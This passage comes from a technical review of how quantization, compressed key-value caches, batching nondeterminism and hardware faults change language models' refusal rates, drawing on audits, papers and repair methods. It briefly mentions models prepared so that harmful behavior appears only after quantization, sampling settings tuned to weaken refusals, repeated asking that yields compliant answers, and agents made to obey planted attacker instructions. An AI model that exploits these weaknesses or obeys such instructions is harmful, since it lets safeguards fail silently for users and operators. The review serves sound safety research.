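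| Model | Format | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
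| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints are on the list. Two others, both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Only the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B passed.

The GGUF files did much better at moderate precision. At 4 bits or more, the refusal rate as scored by a judge model changed by at most 2.73 points, although one of the six 4-bit files failed the audit's wider checks. The largest change was 8.18 points at 3 bits and 16.36 at 2 bits.

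Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9%, and all ten combinations kept their classification. The scoring method still affects the weaker cases. The judged refusal rate changed by at most 8.18 points for any Q3_K_S file, so the Llama-3.2-1B Q3_K_S file reaches the 10-point threshold only on the audit's other refusal measure. The percentages are consistent with a test of 220 prompts, on which a loss of 12.27 points is 27 answers.

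The gap between the 4-bit formats also calls for caution. Judged refusals changed by up to 56.82 points under AWQ and 51.36 under GPTQ, but by only 2.73 under 4-bit GGUF. The GGUF files ran in one program, and the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints in two others. The full-precision baseline appears to be one of the seven GGUF levels. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ results were compared with a baseline from a different program, and differences between the programs, such as how they format a prompt, could account for some of the losses. Rerunning the originals and the 4-bit versions in a single program would settle this.

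The audit also has only one author, used automated judges, and tested no model above the 7-billion-parameter class. It does show that quality scores could not replace refusal tests for these checkpoints, because the scores gave no warning of the lost refusals, whatever caused them. It does not show how often quantization alone would cause such losses in larger models.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

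Kadadekar also noticed that the failing models worded their refusals differently. They used the most common opening less often, varied their openings more and wrote longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index is a weighted sum of changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. Each change is scaled to between 0 and 1.

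For the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the index was 0.43. The share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten dangerous combinations and put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. The best single feature, the change in distinct openings, flagged nine of the ten and gave a low-risk group of the same size.

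Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff on the same 45 versions, so they may not carry over to other models. The index also saves little, because an operator has to run the harmful prompts to compute it and could then just count the refusals.

### Larger models, FP8 and cases with no loss

Several other tests found little or no loss. Reflection AI ran its own safety suite on Beam in three formats. Kharinaev and colleagues had five language experts rate answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested four ordinary safety-trained models on 313 forbidden requests at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

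| Study | Model | Format | Measure | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Beam, 501B | FP8 | Refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% |
| Reflection AI | Beam, 501B | NVFP4 | Refused or redirected | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B | FP8 | Safe answers | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B | AWQ | Safe answers | 92.9% | 93.7% |
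| *Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B | GPTQ | Safe answers | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Llama-3.1-8B | FP8 | Safe answers | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | QUIK, 4-bit | Safe, rated by people | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | QuIP#, 2-bit | Safe, rated by people | 90.6% | 78.8% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | Refusals | 95.8% | 96.2% |
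| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit | Refusals | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | Refusals | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4-bit | Refusals | 75.4% | 78.9% |

The Beam results are the best evidence about large models. The FP8 version uses 8 bits for most of its weights and activations, including the cached attention data. The NVFP4 version rounds only the "expert" layers to 4 bits. These are MLPs, which accounted for most of the refusal behavior when Zong and colleagues copied weights between models. The calibration data for NVFP4 were mostly records of software engineering sessions, yet refusals barely changed. Compliance with harmless requests was also stable, at 81.5% to 82.1%.

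These are the developer's own tests, and they give only overall rates, which would not reveal equal numbers of refusal flips in each direction.

The small gains in the table probably mean little. The largest, 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B, is a difference of 11 requests out of 313. Still, the gains are consistent with Hong and colleagues' 2024 finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness.

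Prosvirnin and colleagues also used the models' activations just before an answer begins to infer which words the models were preparing to produce. In the three Qwen3 models at 4 bits, words linked to compliance became slightly more common on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. The researchers consider this an early sign of weaker safety, but the models did not give more harmful answers, so it is unclear whether the shift has any practical effect.

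The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how safe a quantized model's answers will be. Kharinaev and colleagues used a judge model to score more methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best 4-bit method was QUIK, which keeps some important weights at higher precision and left the share of safe answers at about 93%. On Mistral-7B, QUIK was the worst of the three 4-bit methods, lowering the share from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ lowered it only to 83.1%. On Llama, 89.0% of answers were safe with one 2-bit method, AQLM, compared with 84.4% for one of the 4-bit methods.

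### When the software compresses its memory of the conversation

Serving software also stores activations from earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that the attention layers don't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, this cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often quantize it. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits. They counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance.

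No bit width was safe for every model. With a 4-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, so a routine quality check would have missed the problem. Gemma-2-9B lost almost nothing at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits.

The worst case, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 90.3% at 4 bits. But this model had broken down more generally, since its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, and many of its "compliant" answers may have been useless. It had passed Kadadekar's audit with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ weights, so a model that tolerates rounded weights may not tolerate a rounded cache.

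Qwen2.5-7B also lost refusals with FP8 caches. In the serving program vLLM, 7.1% of its refusals flipped with the E4M3 format and 30.3% with E5M2, which has one fewer mantissa bit. A simulated cache with 256 evenly spaced levels flipped only 0.2%. Beam kept its refusal rate with an FP8 cache, so FP8 caches do not always weaken refusal.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to outliers. When a layer uses one scale for all its channels, the channel with the widest range R sets the step size. A channel with a narrower range R꜀ then gets steps that are far too coarse for it. The average squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, so giving the narrow channel its own scale removes a fraction of that error equal to

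1 − (R꜀ / R)²

In the worked example, the outlier was ten times as large as the biggest ordinary weight. Giving a channel with that ratio its own scale would remove 99% of its expected squared error. If the channels that support refusal are the outliers, R꜀ is close to R and a separate scale helps little.

### Calibration data and fine-tuning

Some methods go further than measuring activations and retrain the model while compressing it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B, using three kinds of small data sets: ten ordinary conversations, ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and harmless-looking instructions paired with answers that encourage the model to obey. At full precision, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of test requests. The table shows the rates at 4 bits.

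| Method, on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary data | Data encouraging obedience | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Gemma-7B followed the same pattern, with rates of 21% to 39% on ordinary data and 53% to 70% on the other two kinds.

Rounding was probably not the main cause. An 8-bit grid has steps about 17 times finer than a 4-bit grid, but with ordinary data the 8-bit rates for Llama-2 were nearly as high as the 4-bit rates, at 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in a full-precision model. The main comparison does not include a version of Llama-2 with the same retraining but no rounding, which would separate the two effects.

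Rounding seems to matter more below 4 bits. With AQLM, the rate for Llama-2 rose from 18.5% at 4 bits to 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits.

AWQ does no retraining, so Chen and colleagues tested it under six sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. Under these settings, full-precision Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 18% to 30% of requests, and the 4-bit AWQ version to 30% to 42%, an average increase of 12 percentage points. The average increase for Gemma-7B was 6 points, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found no increase for that model with AWQ on a different set of prompts. Unusual sampling settings may expose narrow margins between refusing and complying that ordinary tests miss, although neither study tested this explanation.

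Someone can also deliberately prepare a model so that its harmful behavior appears only after quantization.

### Why do models differ?

Damage to the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusing, does not seem to explain why some quantized models refuse less. Kadadekar measured this direction before and after AWQ and GPTQ quantization. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 (an angle under about 14 degrees) for every checkpoint, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

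For a model to refuse, a harmful request must produce a strong enough activation along the refusal direction, and later layers must turn that activation into a refusing token. Quantization can disturb either step even if it leaves the direction intact.

Kadadekar also examined the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. On average, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. But the ratio was about the same in checkpoints that kept refusing as in those that stopped, so it could not be used to predict which would fail. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its first token did not predict this either.

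Xu and colleagues found a more informative difference in the rounding error of the key-value cache. The error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in a model that gained little from separate channel scales as in one that gained a lot. The refusal direction can therefore stay the same while rounding errors move a particular request along it, away from refusal.

Models also differ in how refusal is spread across their layers. Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer's cache flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, no single layer accounted for more than 23.5%, but 33 of the 48 layers each accounted for more than 10%. Protecting the first layer would therefore help Qwen a lot but Yi only a little.

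Model size may also matter. In Kadadekar's audit, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by more than 60 percentage points and that of Llama-3.2-3B by a little over 20. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost refusals while the 24-billion-weight Mistral-Small did not. Larger models may have wider margins or more redundancy, but a 2-bit cache still flipped 98.4% of the refusals of the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5. The small Qwen3 models also kept refusing at 4 bits, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

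### Can developers preserve or restore refusals?

The repairs that use the fewest extra resources keep the most sensitive numbers at higher precision. For Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache, Xu and colleagues kept the first two layers at 16 bits, which cut the share of flipped refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and enlarged the cache by 7%. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, using separate scales for groups of 64 channels cut the share from 91.8% to 2.7%. Separate scales barely helped Qwen, so an operator has to find out which kind of damage quantization does to a given model. Xu and colleagues' procedure for this takes about 35 minutes of GPU time.

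Q-resafe repairs a model after quantization. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the original model and one from the quantized version. It then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answer. To limit side effects, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight w by how strongly it affects the loss L on a set of prompts:

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

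With ordinary training data and 4-bit weights, this repair lowered Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 1.8%, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for the unrepaired methods. The repair has to update a large share of the weights to work this well. The 1.8% rate came from updating the top 60%, while updating only the top 20% left the rate at 13.9%. Training all the weights in the same way worked about as well, at 1.5% to 2.4%, so selecting weights mainly saves time, reducing training from 3.8–9.6 GPU-hours to 1.2.

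For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Under the six sampling settings, the repaired Llama-2 came within about 1.3 points of the full-precision rate. But if the default share of 60% applied here too, the model would need an average of 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings.

Wee and colleagues build safety into the quantization step itself. Their method adjusts the transformations that tame outliers, using three versions of a model: the quantized one, Q; the safety-trained original, F; and the earlier version without safety training, P. It minimizes

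KL(F ‖ Q) − α × KL(P ‖ Q)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. The first term moves Q closer to the safety-trained model, using the tokens to which F gives the highest probability. The second moves Q away from the model without safety training, using the tokens on which F and P differ most. The process used 128 ordinary text samples for calibration and took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant.

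With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% under OSTQuant and 62.6% at full precision. The gain for Qwen2-7B was only 0.3 points. These scores don't establish that the method preserves refusals, because SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test on which the abliterated Llama matched the original.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusals weakened by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model for a new task often weakens its refusals, and most operators quantize the model afterwards anyway. Q-realign first trains a linear classifier for each layer of the original model to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It then chooses the scales and cutoffs for 8-bit rounding to keep each layer's output nearly unchanged on harmless prompts, while moving the activations for harmful prompts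 further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would refuse.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful. The fine-tuned models' harmful score averaged 37.3% across five levels of contamination. Q-realign reduced it to 7.6%, while the best competing defense reduced it to 12.7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 47.2% with Q-realign and 47.9% without it. Q-realign took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

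The Q-realign result shows that the choice of scales and cutoffs can considerably change how often a model refuses, even at 8 bits. Two 8-bit versions of the same model can therefore differ in safety, and testing one does not establish the refusal rate of the other. The result concerns refusals lost in fine-tuning, so it does not show that Q-realign would repair losses caused by rounding.

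## Can batching change whether a model refuses?

Batching can, in rare cases, turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, even when the weights, prompt and settings stay the same. In the most direct test so far, which used small models, the corrected rate was about 0.16%. This happens because the order in which a chip adds numbers can depend on how many other people are using the server.

In practice, greedy decoding often doesn't give the same answer every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that people who build evaluations, regression tests and AI judges tend to assume it does.

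### Why the order of addition matters

Because of rounding, the same numbers added in a different order can give a different sum. In FP16, adjacent values just above 2,048 are 2 apart. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the chip rounds it down to 2,048. Adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, nothing is lost:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

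Adding more numbers makes more results possible. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that produced 102 different sums by adding the same eight numbers in random orders.

Every matrix multiplication, normalization and attention step in a language model sums hundreds or thousands of terms. Kernels usually keep the running totals in FP32, so the rounding differences are far smaller than in the FP16 example, but they can still change the logits.

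### How other people's requests change the order

The kernels that generate text add numbers in an order that is fixed in advance but depends on the size of the batch. Many engineers used to blame varying results on the graphics chip's parallelism, because the order of addition would change unpredictably if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main problem. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave results that were identical to the last bit.

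*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two cores to illustrate how batch size can change the order of addition. With one row, the kernel gives each core half of it and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each core can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If a row contains 2048, 1, 1 and 1 in FP16, its sum is 2050 in a batch of one and 2048 in a batch of four, while the exact answer is 2051.

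The batch size on a busy server changes constantly because serving software admits new requests and removes finished ones between tokens. As a result, the order in which the server adds numbers can change in the middle of an answer. Replaying the same requests in the same batches would produce identical outputs, but a single user can't control which other requests share the batch, so the results look random to that user.

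The order of addition can also depend on how the software divides up a request. A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates one token at a time (decoding). The software may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored attention data from an earlier turn. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32, so 128 tokens fill four blocks if none are cached. If 80 are already in the cache and the kernel processes them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, so it adds the same terms in different groups.

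The content of other users' requests should not affect a model's response. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that the numbers from one request never enter another request's sums, so other requests affect the result only through the size and shape of the batch. Some quantized systems are an exception. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that certain FP8 set-ups compute a single scale for all the activations in a batch, so an unusually large activation in one request could make the rounding coarser for the others.

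"Batch prompting" is different because it puts several questions into one prompt, which changes the text the model reads. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that it can seriously weaken refusals.

### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

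The same pattern appears with other prompts. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text.

This pattern should protect refusals to some extent. A model usually begins to refuse within its first few tokens, so a rounding difference is less likely to coincide with a narrow margin there than over the hundreds of tokens in a long answer. However, neither experiment used harmful requests, and a request near the refusal boundary could have a narrow margin at the first token.

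A change in wording often doesn't change the substance. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school math problems at three levels of load: 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. They used SGLang with its standard settings and greedy decoding.

| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (59.9%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
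| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (36.7%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Accuracy barely moved because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. A refusal rate can likewise barely move while some prompts go from refused to answered and others from answered to refused.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making inference deterministic, cites larger swings in work by Atil and colleagues, where accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* attributes the variation to the implementation. Commercial services may also change their software or hardware between runs, and OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. A swing measured through such a service therefore can't be attributed to batching alone.

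### What expert routing adds

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In some of their layers, a small network called a router scores a set of alternative MLPs, the "experts", and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. This is why Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

Routing can turn a rounding difference into a much larger change in the activations. Suppose a router uses the top eight experts, and the eighth and ninth have almost equal scores. A change in the last digit of either score can swap them, and the token then passes through a different set of weights.

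The batch can also affect the experts' arithmetic. Xin and colleagues explain that the serving software uses the number of tokens in the batch to look up the expert kernel's settings in a table. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, all 18 table entries gave bitwise identical results, so this lookup was harmless for that model.

In the mathematics test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, changed its text more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a dense model. But in a separate set of 26 checks that compared the exact token probabilities for a request in different batches, SGLang's standard settings failed 9 with Llama and 5 with Qwen. The models also differ in size and training, so these results don't establish how much expert routing adds to the variation.

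Some mixture-of-experts designs also limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. Other people's requests can then fill an expert and force a token elsewhere, so the output for one request depends on the content of the others as well as their number. The guarantee that Xin and colleagues offer for their own system does not cover this case, because it assumes that each output is mathematically a function of its own request alone.

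### Making the result independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result, to the last bit, in every batch. For a request x and any two batches B and B′ that contain it:

output(x, B) = output(x, B′)

Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in which the order of addition matters: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. The simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size. Attention needs more care because the number of stored tokens grows as the model generates text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 one time and into a different number of groups another time. The new kernel fixes the size of the groups instead of their number. With a size of 256, it always divides the 1,000 tokens into three full groups and one of 232.

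With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

SGLang adopted the method within weeks. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, ran prompts 50 times in varying batches and reported the results in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs with standard settings, while in deterministic mode each prompt produced the same output every time. The first version of this mode did not support mixture-of-experts models.

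vLLM has a similar mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page in its documentation, the feature is still in beta but works on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The developers have checked it on several mixtures of experts, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Later systems reach the same goal while keeping more of the fast kernels. Most kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* uses this property by processing each prompt alone and then padding every decoding batch to a fixed size with dummy entries.

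*LLM-42* generates tokens normally, then checks them by replaying a block of recent tokens in a fixed-size calculation that always adds numbers in the same order. If the replay produces the same tokens, it releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens up to the first difference, takes the replay's token at that point and continues from there. It also replaces the stored attention data with the replay's version, because small errors there could affect later tokens.

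The number of corrections roughly indicates how often batching changes a token. Gond and colleagues processed 4,096 requests from each of two data sets. Ordinary conversations needed 96 corrections, while requests containing scientific papers needed 3,351. Answers averaged about 190 to 200 tokens, so there was roughly one correction per 8,000 generated tokens for the conversations and one per 240 for the requests with papers.

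*Detent* starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The serving software breaks this invariance by switching between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent identifies the values that drive these choices, fixes as few of them as possible, and tunes the fixed values for the operator's usual traffic.

Each of these guarantees applies to only one combination of model, software and hardware. Outputs can still differ between an NVIDIA H100 and an A100, or between a server with four chips and one with eight. Sampling can also make outputs vary. When Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with a fixed random seed, the output changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used a different sampling method.

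### What determinism costs

A batch-invariant kernel has to use one method for every batch size, so it can't always use the fastest one for each size. The table gives each team's measured slowdown as a multiple of the ordinary software's running time. Where a team reported tokens per second, the multiple is the ratio of the two speeds.

| Method | Measured by | Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
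| First batch-invariant kernels, in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers, Qwen3-8B | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | Average of several workloads, Qwen3-8B | 1.34 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 11 requests, one of which needs determinism | 2.2 |
| LLM-42 | Gond and colleagues | The same 11 requests | 1.02 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Zhao and colleagues | One decoding step for 32 requests | 4.6 |
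| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | The same decoding step | 1.7 |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Xin and colleagues | Several workloads, two larger models | 1.67 to 10.3 |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | The same workloads | 1.04 to 1.17 |

The highest figures for the deterministic modes are partly due to overload. In some of those runs, requests arrived faster than the slower system could answer them, so the queue kept growing. Detent's advantage was smaller when Xin and colleagues gave each system a load it could sustain, but in two such comparisons the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long.

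LLM-42's overhead in the table is low because only one request in 11 needed checking. When Xin and colleagues adapted it to their version of SGLang and required determinism for every request, its typical response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's.

LMSYS acknowledged its deterministic mode was significantly slower and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues suggest that few services use deterministic inference for ordinary traffic also because fast batch-invariant kernels would take a lot of work to develop and maintain for each model and type of chip. If Detent's figures hold up in other settings, speed will be a much weaker reason to avoid deterministic inference.

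### A paired test on refusals

Kadadekar tested refusals directly by giving models the same prompts in different batches at temperature 0. The work has four parts, and each later part narrowed or corrected what the first seemed to show.

The study first scored 31,410 answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Some prompts tested safety with harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite social bias. Others tested capabilities such as knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and served as controls to check whether batching affected safety answers more than others. Under batching, 0.51% of the safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of the capability labels.

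Kadadekar had often sent requests at the same moment without confirming that the server processed them together, which was a possible flaw. In a further run that explicitly placed the prompts in one batch, the safety labels changed in 0.80% of cases. The results matched those of the earlier method 99.4% of the time, so the timing of the requests was not causing the effect.

The automated scoring was a bigger problem and may have produced much of the apparent excess on safety prompts. The hand review that found 17 genuine flips among 63 candidates lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. Scaling the original 0.51% by 17/63 gives a similar figure, 0.14%. That is no higher than the rate for the capability questions, many of which are multiple-choice and so less prone to this kind of scoring error.

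Kadadekar then tested a larger set of 15 models and 127,224 records and did not find the same excess. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the type of safety training a model had received did not predict how easily its labels changed. The rate of label changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models.

Changes toward refusal were also about twice as common as changes toward compliance (159 cases versus 81), so batching does not make models less safe as a general rule. To tell whether compliant answers change more easily than refusals, we would need to know how many of each the models gave originally.

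The best predictor of label changes was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.909 across the 15 models. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a label can't change if the text stays the same. Scoring errors would also strengthen it, because this part of the study used automated pattern matching, and a model that reworded its refusals more often would produce more false flips. Those false flips mean the 2.39% may overstate how often the most sensitive model changed its decision. The correlation is still useful for screening, because comparing two texts takes little compute and doesn't require a judge.

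Kadadekar next tested whether the content of neighbouring requests matters, and found no overall effect across 14,250 prompts run in five kinds of batch, each with eight requests. The test could only have detected a difference of 4.7 percentage points or more, which is about 30 times the corrected rate from the first part. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

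Of the 31 refusal flips in this part, 28 went from refusal to compliance. A starting refusal rate of about 90% would produce this split even if refusals and compliant answers were equally likely to flip, because there would be more refusals to flip. The set-up used FP16, so neighbouring requests shared no FP8 scales, and the arithmetic gives little reason to expect their content to matter.

In the last part, to test what caused the label changes, Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiment and reran them on an H100, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant mode.

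| vLLM mode | Prompts | Texts that changed | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the changes, since the prompts, models and chip were the same in both runs. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching affects refusals, because Kadadekar chose these prompts for their instability. Some of the 22 may also be rewordings like those the hand review rejected.

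A rate of 0.16% would mean one or two changed answers in a test of 1,000 prompts, in either direction. It is uncertain how well this rate applies to a commercial service, because it comes from three small models, a single reviewer decided which flips were genuine, and no experiment used a very large model spread over many chips. Larger models might have wider margins on harmful requests, which would make flips rarer, but many are also mixtures of experts and write longer answers, which could make flips more common. Kadadekar considers quantization a much larger risk and recommends checking it first, then testing refusals at the batch setting that users will get.

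### Batching compared with ordinary sampling

Most chat services sample their tokens, so a model can give different answers to the same harmful request even if its arithmetic is reproducible. Larsen measured this variation by running 876 harmful requests with several random seeds. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers at the same temperature did not all receive the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance).

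| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Kadadekar's corrected batching rate of 0.16%, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. Larsen's stability index, the share of a request's answers that have the most common label, allows a closer comparison. It averaged 94.2% at temperature 1, so 5.8% of answers differed from the most common label. That is about 36 times Kadadekar's rate, although the two studies used different models, prompts and labels.

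The changes at temperature 0 need a separate explanation, since random seeds have no effect under greedy decoding. Larsen found that all five texts were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B but only 17.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, so the inference stack was producing different text from the same input. Larsen used vLLM with batches of 32 and no determinism settings, and considers batched floating-point arithmetic the likely cause. Larsen did not repeat the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which would confirm this.

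The judge model also caused some label changes, because it ran at its default temperature of 1. When all five answers to a request were identical, it still labeled them inconsistently for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5. If it was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, it would account for only 1 or 2 of Llama's roughly 45 label changes at temperature 0, but about 51 of Qwen2.5's 81. This extrapolation is rough because answers that vary in wording are probably harder to label consistently.

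The three-way labels also count small shifts, such as from partial compliance to refusal. When Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests with any change across all temperatures and seeds fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. These small shifts and the judge's inconsistency help explain why Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are so much higher than Kadadekar's.

Batching adds little to the randomness of a service that already samples its tokens. Gond and colleagues note that rounding differences typically move the logits only slightly. In the earlier example of a choice between two tokens at temperature 1, even a shift of 0.1 logits changed the probability of the refusing token by at most 2.5 percentage points. For any request near the boundary between refusal and compliance, asking again matters far more, because it gives the user a fresh random draw. Across Larsen's four models,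 13% of model-request pairs produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 attempts.

Batching would matter more if a service decoded refusals greedily and sampled only its other answers, as *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes. The software starts each answer with greedy decoding and compares the opening with a list of known refusals. As soon as the opening stops matching, the software discards it and samples an answer at the chosen temperature. Otherwise, the user gets the greedy refusal. This removes most of the randomness from requests that the model would refuse at temperature 0, but a rounding difference in the first few tokens could still determine whether the software returns the refusal or samples an answer.

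## Can random hardware faults change safety behavior?

A random hardware fault can change how safely a model behaves, but most faults have no effect, crash the program or turn the answer into nonsense. Researchers have mostly measured how faults affect accuracy, so the evidence about refusals is indirect. The most direct test, from October 2026, used AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. On average, random faults barely changed how often the agents obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. But one fault raised that rate by 12 percentage points without making the agent worse at its tasks.

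### Types of fault

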